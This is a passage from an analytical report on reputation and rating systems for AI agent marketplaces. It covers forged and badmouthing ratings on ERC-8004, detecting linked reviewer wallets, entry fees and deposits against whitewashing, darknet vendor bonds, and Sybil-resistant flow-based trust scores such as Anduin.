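Many registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had never had a description file, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. An owner may have good reason to register an agent before it is ready, but most owners who added a file later did so within a day. A file doesn't prove much either, since 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared one stock description of a trading agent.

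On Base, reviewers also rated 11,800 placeholder agents that had no file, and so no published address where a buyer could hire them.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet if buyers are to rely on it when somebody may be attacking it:

- All the ratings in the score measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings can't move the score far.
- Each rating reflects a deal that others can verify.
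- Moving the score costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

The registry's plain average met none of them. The standard lets reviewers put almost any number in the score field, because developers may want to record response times or earnings as well as opinions. On Base, 764 ratings exceeded 100, and 730 of those reported revenues. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 would lower the average even if only ratings with that label were counted.

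The researchers looked for evidence of a deal by searching the file attached to each rating for a payment reference or a task number. Almost none of the files had either. They also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a digital-dollar payment of the kind x402 uses.

This doesn't prove that 99% of ratings are fake, since an agent can pay in another currency or use a free service. Some ratings probably never involved a purchase, because common labels include reachability and contract risk, which a monitoring service can assess without buying anything. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David made a separate count on Ethereum and found that about 95% of agents had no ratings from clients by 9 June. A reader replied that much of the activity may take place off the blockchain. A buyer still can't tell which ratings come from customers.

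### How many fake ratings it takes

Suppose a seller has n ratings with an average of m and wants an average of τ. If scores have no upper limit, one fake rating is enough. Its value must be

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

If a seller has 20 ratings averaging 80, a forger can raise the average to 90 with a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. Additional honest ratings don't prevent the attack, since the forger only has to choose a larger number. The ERC-8004 contract accepts values up to 10³⁸.

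If the contract caps scores at a maximum M, the forger needs several fake ratings at the cap:

k = n × (τ − m) / (M − τ), rounded up

With a cap of 100, the same seller needs 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 ratings of 100. The number needed now grows with the number of honest ratings, so a long record gives some protection, but few agents have one. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of these agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

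An attacker can also use fake ratings to pull a score down, which is called badmouthing. If ratings have no lower limit, one rating of −130 cuts the seller's average from 80 to 70. If ratings can't go below zero, three zeros are enough. Raising the average from 80 to 90 takes 20 ratings of 100. Good sellers are easier to damage than to promote because their scores are already close to the top. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

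The costs in the table are the median fees for posting one rating. At Base's price, 20 fake ratings cost about five cents, plus a little to set up the wallets. If a seller can fake an established seller's record that cheaply, its future profit under a new name, V_new, is almost as high as under its old one, V_old. Under the honesty condition, only the deposit then deters the seller from cheating.

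Badmouthing also weakens the incentive by lowering V_old. An honest seller has less reason to protect a score that a rival can ruin for a cent or a blackmailer can threaten to ruin.

For comparison, the median Base agent with traceable x402 income had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of an attack on Base. That income reflects past sales and doesn't measure what a forger would gain.

### Tracing reviewers through their funding

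A new wallet needs the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on back to a common source. They treated reviewers with the same source as a possible coordinated group, even if the reviewers worked on different blockchains. The flagged reviewers in the table come from these groups.

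The method can mistakenly link strangers. A crypto exchange may send currency to thousands of customers from one wallet, so two people who bought their first coins there would appear to have the same funder. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts but don't mention excluding exchanges, which often pay from ordinary wallets. A platform that pays its users' first fees would also make them appear linked.

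On Base, 669 ratings carried the reference number of an x402 payment. The payments did take place, and 668 of them went to the same escrow contract. Yet 92.6% of all ratings with a claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Sellers may have been paying themselves through the escrow, or the platform may have funded its customers' wallets. The funding trace doesn't show which.

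The method also misses forgers who hide the connection. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, which the main test ignores. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. The researchers found the group only by tracing the contract's transactions back to the operator.

Flagged reviewers' ratings are often better evidence of forgery than their funding. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder posted 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. Of the rated Ethereum agents that declared a service, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers. For agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. This looks like deliberate promotion of the agents that buyers were most likely to hire.

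The ratings on BNB Smart Chain are harder to interpret. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 of them, about three quarters of the total, and nearly three quarters of those were a score of 70. When agents also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings tended to raise their scores. The flagged reviewers could have been badmouthing these agents, but giving the same middling score to hundreds of agents looks more like an automated routine. The flagged percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers that a cautious buyer shouldn't count as independent, not the share that committed fraud.

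### Leaving the filtering to buyers

In a draft of the Ethereum standard, the protocol's role is to make "signals public" in a common format, while other services judge the reviewers. The standard's designers never offered the plain average as a measure of trust, and the current contract calculates one only if the buyer supplies a list of reviewers to include. In the developers' discussion of the standard, one participant defended a similar choice about deposits, arguing that a single built-in scheme would suit too few of the ways people use agents.

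This defence works for a buyer that already knows some reliable reviewers. A company could count only ratings from its own agents and its regular partners' agents. But a buyer with no such contacts has to choose among strangers again, and a forger can invent reviewers with good records as easily as sellers. At the time of Xiong and colleagues' study, the expected services for judging reviewers had not yet developed. One project, Helixa, calculated its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only buyers who use Helixa.

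A buyer could instead apply the funding test itself. On Base, this would leave 86.8% of rated agents with no rating. If the buyer also required a claimed proof of payment, 57 of the 122,798 ratings would remain. Filtering can therefore protect a buyer from false praise, but it usually leaves the buyer knowing nothing about the seller.

Later counts give little sign that the pool of reviewers has improved. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with figures updated to 1 September 2026, reports 505,567 ratings on 16 blockchains from only 21,872 addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses had written all 29,626 ratings, and on Gnosis, a smaller blockchain, a single address had written every one. A buyer that checks only whether an agent has ratings would not notice how few addresses wrote them.

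The first Ethereum draft of the standard required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it, and a later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version in use has neither rule. The score limit would have blocked the single rating of 290. Authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to badmouth an agent, but a seller could still have authorised its own wallets to rate it, or refused authorisation to a client it planned to cheat.

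### Medians, caps and proof of payment

Replacing the average with the median, the middle rating when all are put in order, stops one extreme number from deciding the score, but it doesn't stop a forger with many wallets. If a seller has 20 ratings of exactly 80, then 20 fake ratings of 100 raise the median to 90. Raising a capped average to 90 also takes 20 fakes, but a 21st raises the median to 100. If an agent has only one honest rating, a single fake moves the median halfway to the fake rating.

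A median also hides occasional cheating. If everyone rates honestly, a seller that delivers perfect work to four buyers in five and nothing to the fifth has a median rating of 100 but an average of 80. Buyers who use a median should therefore also check the share of very bad ratings, although badmouthers can forge these.

Capping each reviewer's influence limits wallets that rate the same agent repeatedly, as one wallet on Base did 1,181 times. If each wallet could rate an agent only once, the nine Ethereum reviewers' 90 ratings would fall to 27. But the cap would not remove any of the 800 ratings from the 80 Base wallets, because each wallet rated each agent only once. Xiong and colleagues recommend applying a single cap to all wallets with the same source of funds. A forger can get around this by funding each wallet separately, while honest customers of one exchange would share a single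 vote.

Proof of payment is the most promising of the three against badmouthing. ERC-8004 reviewers can attach a payment reference, but the contract doesn't check it. A stricter contract could accept a rating only if the reviewer had already paid the agent's registered wallet. A rival would then have to pay the agent it wanted to harm before it could leave a bad rating. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar rule in a system that rates strangers through payment flows.

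This protection is weak when the service costs a cent, since three bad ratings would cost three cents plus fees. Giving larger purchases more weight would help, because a rival would have to spend $1,200 to count as much as three buyers of the $400 program. A participant in the Ethereum developers' discussion proposed requiring anyone who reports an agent for misconduct to post a small bond, and giving others time to challenge the report. That would discourage false reports, but a buyer who had lost one cent would probably not bother to post a bond, and someone would have to judge the challenges.

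Proof of payment does much less to stop sellers from praising themselves, because they get their money back. A seller can send one cent from each of 20 wallets to its own agent and post 20 ratings. This costs about 39 cents in total, at 1.7 cents to settle each payment and 0.27 cents to post each rating. The fictitious settlements on Base showed that some x402 wallets already pay themselves.

A strict rule could also shut out honest buyers. Nearly all the referenced payments on Base went through a shared escrow contract, where the first transfer shows only that somebody paid the escrow. The rating contract would need the escrow's own records to identify which agent did the job, and publishing those records would reveal who buys from whom.

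Buying from yourself is expensive only when someone else takes part of each payment. If a platform takes a 5% commission, 20 fake purchases of the $400 program cost the seller $400 in commission. That is more than the $300 the seller saves by doing one sloppy job, but less than the $600 it saves by doing two.

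## Making a new name cost something

Whitewashing and forging ratings are easy because new names are free. A market can charge for each name, require a deposit, or make newcomers do computing work or wait before they trade. If it does none of these, its established traders can still protect themselves by treating newcomers badly. In the honesty condition, each measure either lowers V_new, the profit a cheat can expect under a new name, or raises B, the deposit it can lose. These measures also burden honest newcomers.

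### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick calculated how badly a market has to treat newcomers when new names are free. In their model, a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 1, and the victim loses 1 point. A share α of the players leaves each round.

Punishing only the guilty fails when players can change names freely, and having everyone cheat forever after one offence lets a single accident end cooperation for good. A milder rule has everyone cheat for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again, but it works only if accidents are extremely rare. Suppose a market has 10,000 players, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per round of cheating by accident, perhaps because of a network fault. There would be an average of ten accidents a round, and only about one round in 22,000 would pass without any, so the players would spend nearly all their time punishing one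 another.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a convention they call "paying your dues":

- Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans in good standing.
- When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates. The veteran cheats in some rounds, which a public random signal selects, and cooperates in the rest.
- A player that breaks these rules loses its good standing, and everyone cheats it until it starts again as a newcomer.

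A veteran that cheats a newcomer when the signal calls for it stays in good standing. Real dues are usually milder than being cheated. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. An agent with no record could likewise deliver first and be paid afterwards.

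### How much mistreatment is enough

A player that breaks the rules gains 1 point now. With probability 1 − α it is still in the market next round, but as a newcomer instead of a veteran. This hurts it only if the signal calls for dues, which happens with probability q. If it then meets a veteran, it gets −1 instead of 1 and so loses 2 points. If it meets a newcomer, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have collected as a veteran, so it loses 1. Since a share α of the players are newcomers, its average loss in a dues round is

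2 × (1 − α) + 1 × α = 2 − α

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if (1 − α) × q × (2 − α) is at least 1. The smallest probability that deters it is

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

At α = 0.1, q is 1 / (0.9 × 1.9), or about 0.58, so veterans have to cheat newcomers in 58% of rounds.

The loss to the whole market follows from the payoffs. Two cooperators earn 2 points between them, while a veteran and the newcomer it cheats earn 2 − 1 = 1, so each act of cheating destroys one point. The only players that cheat on purpose are veterans who meet newcomers in a dues round. Their share of all players is

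(1 − α) × α × q = α / (2 − α)

The average player therefore cooperates in a fraction 1 − α/(2 − α) of rounds and earns an average of that many points per round. At α = 0.1, both values are about 0.947, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

A player that cheats every round and keeps changing its name now earns 0.947 points a round, the same as an honest player. It earned 2 when everyone trusted newcomers.

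| Players leaving each round | Average stay | Rounds in which veterans cheat newcomers | Gains from cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 58% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 76% | 14.3% |

If more than about 38% of players leave each round, the formula gives a probability above one, so even cheating every newcomer would not be enough. Agent markets could reach that rate if owners create a newly named agent for each task and then delete it. Owners who want their agents treated well should let them share a name that outlasts the task.

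### Why no other convention does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable convention achieves noticeably more cooperation while new names are free. The result holds if turnover is below 30%, accidents are rare, and the market is large enough that somebody has an accident in nearly every round.

A returning cheat looks exactly like a real newcomer. Treating newcomers badly only after rounds with unusually many cheats would not deter cheating in a large market, because one player's cheating hardly changes the total and so hardly affects how newcomers are treated. To deter it, veterans must be able to expect at least one point more from future rounds than newcomers can. Having veterans cheat newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap, because the veteran gains half of what the newcomer loses.

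Feldman and Chuang found a much larger loss in a different model, where one trader at a time decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another. Traders with shared records can drive out whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, assuming that half the traders start with a good record. Even after the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to how often traders help strangers, so traders who help 40% of the time get only 40% of the possible gains.

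One reason for this difference is how the two models treat caution. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a trader that refuses anyone, even a stranger, gets a bad mark, and others then refuse to help it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, veterans who follow the convention keep their good standing. A rating system for agents should therefore not penalise a seller for turning down an unknown client.

### Entry fees

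If a market charges for names, its veterans can treat newcomers well. Feldman and Chuang calculate the minimum fee by dividing the extra gain from cheating once by the chance of playing another round. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and α = 0.1, the fee is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11 points. An honest player earns 10 points during an average stay, so it can easily afford this. The fee is also less wasteful than dues, because somebody receives the money.

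An entry fee works less well when players value money differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a unit of money is worth a whole point to poor players but only a hundredth of a point to wealthy ones. A fee of 1.11 units deters poor players from cheating but is too small to deter wealthy ones. Deterring the wealthy takes a fee of 111 units, which no poor player will pay to earn 10 points. A fee between the two can shut out the poor and still fail to stop wealthy cheats.

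The same problem arises if players value money equally but have different amounts to gain. A fee large enough to deter the seller in the $50,000 server purchase would keep out every seller of one-cent data. Even a one-dollar fee would be large for most agents. The average payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was about nine cents, and Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent with traceable income on Base had received only $0.70 in total.

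Friedman and Resnick considered sharing the fees among the players, so that honest ones get their money back on average. But players who leave early would still lose money, and others might stay only to collect their share. An operator that owns a tenth of the names would also recover a tenth of its own fees. If the marketplace keeps the fees instead, it profits each time a banned cheat comes back under a new name.

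A seller has already paid its fee when it decides whether to cheat, so the fee deters cheating only if the seller wants to come back.

### A small charge in the laboratory

*Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015) tested how people behave when they can hide a bad record. In the experiment, 236 people at the University of Michigan played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with changing partners. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both cheated, while a player who cheated a cooperator earned 30. After each round there was a 95% chance of another.

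In some sessions, players could hide their identification numbers, either for free or for 2 points a round. A player who hid appeared to their partner as anonymous, and that round's choice did not go on the player's record. Depending on the session, either the whole group or only the player's past partners could see that record.

| Who could see the record | Rounds hidden when free | Rounds hidden for 2 points | Fall in cooperation when hiding was free |
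|---|---|---|---|
| Past partners | 39.5% | 3.3% | 31.9 percentage points |
| Whole group | 30.0% | 2.9% | 18.6 percentage points |

The last column compares free hiding with sessions in which nobody could hide. With the charge, cooperation was statistically indistinguishable from those sessions.

The charge worked even though it left cheating profitable within a round. A player who paid to hide and cheated a cooperator earned 28 points instead of 25. Kamei suggests that paying to hide made a player look more suspicious, so partners were more likely to cheat back. The suspicion was justified, since players who hid cooperated in only about 5% to 13% of those rounds, depending on the session.

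Whitewashers are harder to spot than Kamei's anonymous players, because they look like honest newcomers. Players in the experiment also couldn't run several names at once. The results suggest that a small charge can help people settle on honest behaviour, but an operator that only compares costs and gains would need a larger charge to behave honestly.

### What darknet sellers paid

Silk Road first auctioned a limited number of seller accounts and later charged a fixed fee for each, according to *Silk Road (marketplace)*. The Daily Dot reports that the site began charging 10 bitcoins on 1 July 2011 and raised the price afterwards.

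*A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces* (2021) surveyed 41 later markets. Most charged new sellers a "vendor bond" of $100 to $500, and World Market charged $1,500. Only some markets refunded the bond. On the others it was an entry fee, and the survey lists it among the markets' sources of income.

These sums were small compared with what a seller could steal. The average order in Eschenbaum and Liebert's data was about $255, so a scammer with no goods could recover $500 from two prepaid orders and $1,500 from six. Markets therefore also limited who could take payment in advance. World Market allowed it only after 250 sales worth $25,000 in total, with at least 90% positive feedback.

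Some markets waived the bond for sellers who could prove, for example with their encryption key, that they had a good record elsewhere. These sellers already had a reputation to lose. But a seller can use one good record to join ten markets without posting a bond, then cheat on all of them at once while risking only that one reputation.

Traders also found ways around entry fees. A market called KickAss charged $450 for access but let trusted members invite others for free. The survey found that people often resold invitations to such markets elsewhere, sometimes for a fraction of the official price.

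Hydra, a large Russian market, instead charged sellers rent of $400 a month, or $125 a month if they paid for a year in advance. If a market bans a cheat and keeps the prepaid rent, the payment works like a deposit that shrinks from $1,500 to nothing over the year.

None of this shows how much fraud the charges prevented. The survey describes the markets' rules but doesn't compare their fraud rates, and markets with higher bonds also tended to have better reputations.

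### How large a deposit has to be

Unlike an entry fee, a refundable deposit also deters a seller that plans to leave. If the deposit is the only safeguard, it has to be at least

B = g / (d × s)

where g and d are the gain and the chance of detection from the honesty condition, and s is the share of the deposit that a detected cheat forfeits.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for markets run by agents, puts d at 0.805 and s at 0.33. An agent must therefore lock up about 3.8 times what it could gain by cheating. With other assumptions about detection, the multiple ranges from 3.35 to 4.81. For the $400 software job, the required deposit is $600 if a cheat can lose all of it, but $1,800 if a cheat can lose only a third, so an honest seller has much more money tied up.

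When a market sets a deposit, it has to count what the seller could gain by cheating on every deal it can make before anyone reacts. A $600 deposit is enough for one software job where sloppy work saves the seller $300, but a seller that takes 100 such jobs at once can save $30,000. The market can either require another $600 for each additional open job or refuse new jobs once the deposit is fully committed. It also has to stop the seller from withdrawing the deposit until buyers have had time to complain.

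*AgentCity* requires a separate registration deposit from every name, equal to 10% of the value of the task. An attacker with ten names would have to lock up the task's full value. But if the task is worth $50,000 and the attacker gets the deposits back after a week, it loses about $48 in interest, at 5% a year. The deposits are a serious obstacle only if the attacker is short of cash or stands to lose them because somebody can prove that the ten names did something wrong.

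For a single large deal, escrow requires less money than a deposit. If there is an 80% chance of proving fraud, a new seller would have to deposit $62,500 to guarantee the $50,000 server purchase. Escrow requires only the buyer's $50,000, so an honest seller with little capital can still take part.

### When nobody can establish fault

Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to forfeitable bonds because a bond needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, and internet users often distrust such authorities. With a fee, buyers still have to notice cheating and avoid the cheater's name, but nobody has to rule on the misbehavior or have the power to take the seller's money.

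*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Paying the injured party compensates it but also gives buyers a reason to make false complaints; paying the pool instead avoids this. The proposal also requires owners to verify their legal identities before their agents can enter the market, whereas the victim of a pseudonymous agent may be able to recover only the bond.

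The deposit must be much larger if fault is hard to prove. Suppose a data seller could gain $3,600 by inventing prices, and buyers could prove it only one time in 20. The seller would have to deposit $72,000.

A larger deposit also makes wrong decisions more expensive for honest sellers. Suppose the deposit is the only thing keeping the seller of the $400 program honest. Good work earns it $20 and sloppy work $320. If the judge seizes the deposit after a share d of sloppy jobs and a share f of good ones, honesty pays at least as well when

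20 − f × B ≥ 320 − d × B

so the deposit must be at least 300 / (d − f) dollars. If the judge catches 80% of sloppy work and wrongly punishes 5% of good work, that comes to $400. An honest seller then loses 5% of $400 per job on average, which is its entire $20 profit. With a less accurate judge, no deposit works at this price, because one large enough to deter sloppy work also drives honest sellers away. A judge that can't tell good work from bad punishes both equally often, and even an enormous deposit then gives the seller no reason to do good work.

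### Computing work and waiting time

A market can require newcomers to solve a puzzle for each new name, one that takes a computer a certain amount of work. This needs no payment system and no judge. But nobody receives the computing time the newcomer gives up, which is why Friedman and Resnick call time-consuming registration wasteful.

Requiring computing work for each new name also does little to stop anyone who can rent computers. If an hour of processor time costs five cents, 1,000 names that each require a one-hour puzzle cost $50. An attacker with specialised chips may pay less per puzzle than an honest newcomer with an ordinary computer. Many darknet markets also use visual puzzles, such as reading a clock face, to keep software out, but a market for agents can't do this because its honest customers are software too.

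Making newcomers wait seems fairer, because rich and poor wait equally long. There is also some evidence that older accounts are safer. Andrei and Veltri (2025), in *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, counted how many of about 1.15 million AlphaBay reviews contained words such as "scammer". Scam reports fell steeply over a seller's first 100 days and then more slowly. They fell sharply again after 600 days, but few sellers had been active that long, so this drop is uncertain. The count may also include some reviews that say a seller is not a scammer.

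These figures don't show that waiting makes sellers honest. Many of the worst sellers leave early, so the old accounts belong to those who stayed. Those sellers had also been trading all that time, not just waiting.

An attacker can defeat a waiting period by registering names in bulk ahead of time. If each name has to wait 30 days, the attacker can register 1,000 names on the same day and use them all a month later. If it also registers 100 more every day, another 100 will become usable each day from then on. The wait delays its first fraud but not the later ones. An honest newcomer with a single name loses a month's business.

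Requiring a deposit during the wait adds little, because holding $100 for 30 days at 5% annual interest costs 41 cents. Rent is more effective because operators have to pay for every name for as long as they keep it. Even at Hydra's discounted rate, keeping 1,000 names for a year would cost $1.5 million.

Andrei and Veltri also found more scam reports for products whose descriptions had a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. A cheat can write a polished description with little effort, and an agent can write thousands for almost no money, so buyers shouldn't treat polished writing as a sign of commitment.

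### When one operator runs thousands of names

The table compares what these measures cost an honest newcomer and an operator with 1,000 names, with illustrative amounts.

| Requirement for each name | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost of 1,000 names | Deters a seller about to quit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Poor terms at first | Poor terms at first, for every name | No |
| $10 fee | $10 | $10,000 | No |
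| $10 deposit | Interest on $10 | Interest on $10,000, plus any forfeited deposits | Yes, if somebody can prove fault |
| One hour of computing | 5 cents | $50 or less | No |
| 30-day wait | A month's trade | One month's delay in total | No |

Fees, deposits and dues apply to each name, so an operator can't avoid them by splitting its business across several names. But extra names multiply its gains as well as its costs. If the operator can take $50 under each name before buyers react, a $10 fee still leaves a profit of $40 a name, or $40,000 from 1,000 names. The fee makes this unprofitable only if the market also limits each new name to less than $10 of undelivered orders.

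A deposit can rise with the amount a seller wants to trade, which avoids much of the unfairness of a flat fee. Suppose buyers can prove half of all cheating, and a seller loses its whole deposit when they do. A newcomer with $10 could accept orders on which it could gain up to $5 by cheating, while a seller with $10,000 could accept orders on which it could gain up to $5,000. An operator gets no advantage from dividing the $10,000 among 1,000 names, because the most it could gain across all of them is still $5,000.

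Small exemptions undo this protection. A market might let every newcomer trade $1 without a deposit so that poor sellers can get started. An operator with 10,000 free names could then take $10,000. To keep the exemption, the market would need to cap the total that all newcomers together can trade without deposits, but an attacker could use up that cap before any honest newcomer arrived.

It is harder to set a price for names used to forge ratings, because those names don't need to hold anyone's money. Charging each reviewer $1 would raise the cost of 20 fake ratings on Base from about five cents to $20. But an operator could use the same 20 names to promote hundreds of sellers and spread the $20 across all those sellers. The fee would also discourage honest reviews, since few buyers would pay $1 to review a one-cent purchase.

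## Rating strangers through chains of payments and vouching

Charging for names makes fakes more expensive, but an operator can still profit from thousands of them if each one brings in more than it costs. A buyer can instead check who has dealt with a stranger before, and count only the traders it has some reason to trust. An operator then gains nothing by having its fake names vouch for one another. This method requires a record of past dealings, which newcomers don't have.

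### Why vouching alone fails

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer could tell whether two names belong to different parties when no central authority certifies them. The computer can test the names itself or rely on other names it has already accepted.

A test has to demand something of each participant that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 100 participants. If the tests run at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for any number of names.

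Vouching doesn't stop an attacker from creating many false identities. If a market admits anyone whom five members vouch for, an attacker who controls five members can use them to admit a million more. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can gain many identities if members test applicants at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and each applicant needs ten of them to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different name to each group of ten and end up with 100 names.

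Ruling out such attacks would require, among other things, that all participants have nearly equal resources and test every name at the same time, which no large network can arrange. But Douceur's proof concerns identifying fake names, and a market can limit the total trust they gain even if no one ever finds out which names are fake.

### Scores that depend on who is asking

Most rating systems give each seller one score that every buyer sees. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no such score can resist Sybil attacks if its formula treats all names alike. An attacker can copy the whole network of traders and ratings, using a fake name for each trader. The fake version of the best-rated seller then has the same ratings as the real one, from raters with the same records, so the formula must give both the same score. On a public ledger, the attacker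 can see everything it needs to copy.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the attacker may add only one extra name rather than a full copy. Even then, every formula that treats names alike is vulnerable, including PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

Cheng and Friedman also found conditions under which a score can resist fake identities if it is calculated from a particular trader's position, such as the buyer's. The fakes may give each other perfect ratings, but they all score zero if the buyer has no link to their network.

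EigenTrust, an algorithm designed for file-sharing networks, gives each participant a single score that everyone uses. The calculation starts from a few participants that the network already trusts. It weights each participant's opinions of others by that participant's own score, and repeats until the scores settle.

Suppose that each round, every participant passes 80% of its score to those it rates well, and the other 20% goes back to the starting group. A ring of fakes that rate only each other then loses 20% of its score each round. If honest participants pass the ring an amount x each round, its score settles at x / 0.2, or 5x, however many fakes it contains. That is five times the score of a single participant that received x and rated only outsiders who passed nothing back. If nothing went back to the starting group, the ring would lose nothing and its score would keep growing. The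 protection depends on choosing a starting group with no attackers in it, and somebody has to make that choice for everyone.

### How maximum flow limits fakes

Maximum flow treats trust like water in pipes. Each link between two agents has a capacity, such as the amount one has paid the other, and a seller's score is the most that can flow to it from the buyer. Suppose a buyer has this network:

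| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Alder | $10 |
| Buyer | Birch | $6 |
| Alder | Cedar | $7 |
| Birch | Cedar | $4 |
| Alder | Dock | $2 |
| Dock | each of 1,000 fakes | $1,000 |
| Each fake | Elm | $1,000 |

Cedar scores $11, because $7 can reach it through Alder and $4 through Birch. Elm scores only $2, because all of its apparent million dollars' worth of support depends on the $2 link from Alder to Dock. Another million fakes would not raise that score. In general, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut the seller off from the buyer.

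A seller can't raise its own flow score by adding fakes, but it may be able to lower a rival's. Alder scores $10, just behind Cedar. If Alder drops its link to Cedar, Cedar falls to $4 and Alder comes first. Loiseau notes that PathRank, which scores sellers by the shortest chain of trust leading to them, resists both kinds of manipulation. A seller can't overtake a rival by dropping a link, because any seller on the shortest chain to that rival already ranks above it.

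Each of the 1,000 fakes also scores $2, so a buyer that uses each score as a separate spending limit and tries them all will lose $2,000 through a link worth $2.

*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studied this problem among agents that do work for one another. In its example, an attacker does ten units of work for somebody, creates three fake agents and reports that each has done ten units of work for it. Each fake can then ask for work in return. Seuken and Parkes proved that if one agent can pass on its full standing to any number of others, and no agent can gain by misreporting its own work, an attacker can obtain unlimited work for a fixed effort. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* later showed that this result does not hold under stricter definitions of what counts as a benefit.

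Seuken and Parkes's own remedy is to lower an agent's standing each time somebody receives work because of that agent's report. In the network above, the first $2 payment to a fake would use up the link from Alder to Dock, and the other 999 fakes would drop to zero. A fake can still obtain a little work this way, but the attacker can't repeat this without doing more work itself.

### Reading trust from x402 payments

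Anduin is a rating system that applies maximum flow to agents' purchases. Ramji and colleagues built it from 66 million x402 payments, totaling $6.1 million, that 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 sellers between March and August 2026. Nobody has to write a review or post a deposit, because the payments are already on public ledgers.

A route to a new seller always has three links. It runs from the buyer to a seller it has paid, then to another customer of that seller, and then to a new seller that customer has paid. A new seller that none of these customers has paid gets no rating.

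Ramji and colleagues tested three ways of scoring these routes. Suppose a buyer has paid a known seller $4. One fellow customer has paid the known seller and the candidate $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

- **Plain flow** lets the fellow customers share the buyer's $4, so the candidate scores 4.
- **Summed flow** gives each fellow customer its own copy of the $4. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a score of 5.
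- **Amplified flow** pools the copies. Two fellow customers make the buyer's link worth $8, the larger customer can use most of it, and the candidate scores 8.

The accuracy test used 90 days of payments, up to 21 June, to check whether each rule could predict the next new seller a buyer would pay. Of the 136,646 buyers in that period, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. The test covers the 813 of those who paid an established seller for the first time. Each had about 381 candidate sellers on average. Amplified flow ranked the right seller first for 23.6% of these buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers.

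Much of that improvement comes simply from looking at fellow customers. Collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", only counts the fellow customers who have paid a candidate, and it was right for 23.2% of buyers. That differs from Anduin's best result by about three buyers out of 813.

The test also measures what buyers chose, not whether they got what they paid for, so correctly predicting purchases from a popular fraud would count as a success. Some buyers may not have chosen independently. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 settlements on Base stayed within clusters of linked wallets, but Anduin removes only payments that a wallet makes to itself. If one operator runs many wallets that buy from the same services, their purchases are easy to predict.

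### What it costs to reach the top

Anduin costs more to fool than collaborative filtering. To make its seller appear first to a buyer, an attacker creates fake customers, has them pay sellers the buyer already knows, and then has them pay its own seller. The attacker recovers the money paid to its own seller, minus fees, but loses what it pays the known sellers. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can never exceed the total it pays the known sellers, however many fake customers it creates.

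They calculated the cheapest attack on all 813 buyers at once. These buyers had spent $41,331 between them.

| Ranking rule | Right seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
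| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Attacking amplified flow costs 20% of the buyers' total spending, against 0.9% for collaborative filtering. Amplified flow's accuracy is 22.8% here, rather than 23.6%, because the attack costs use a different measure of payment size. Ranking sellers by number of customers appears to protect first place best, but only because one seller had so many customers that overtaking it would take 12.8 million payments. An attacker could reach the top 25 in that ranking for $310.

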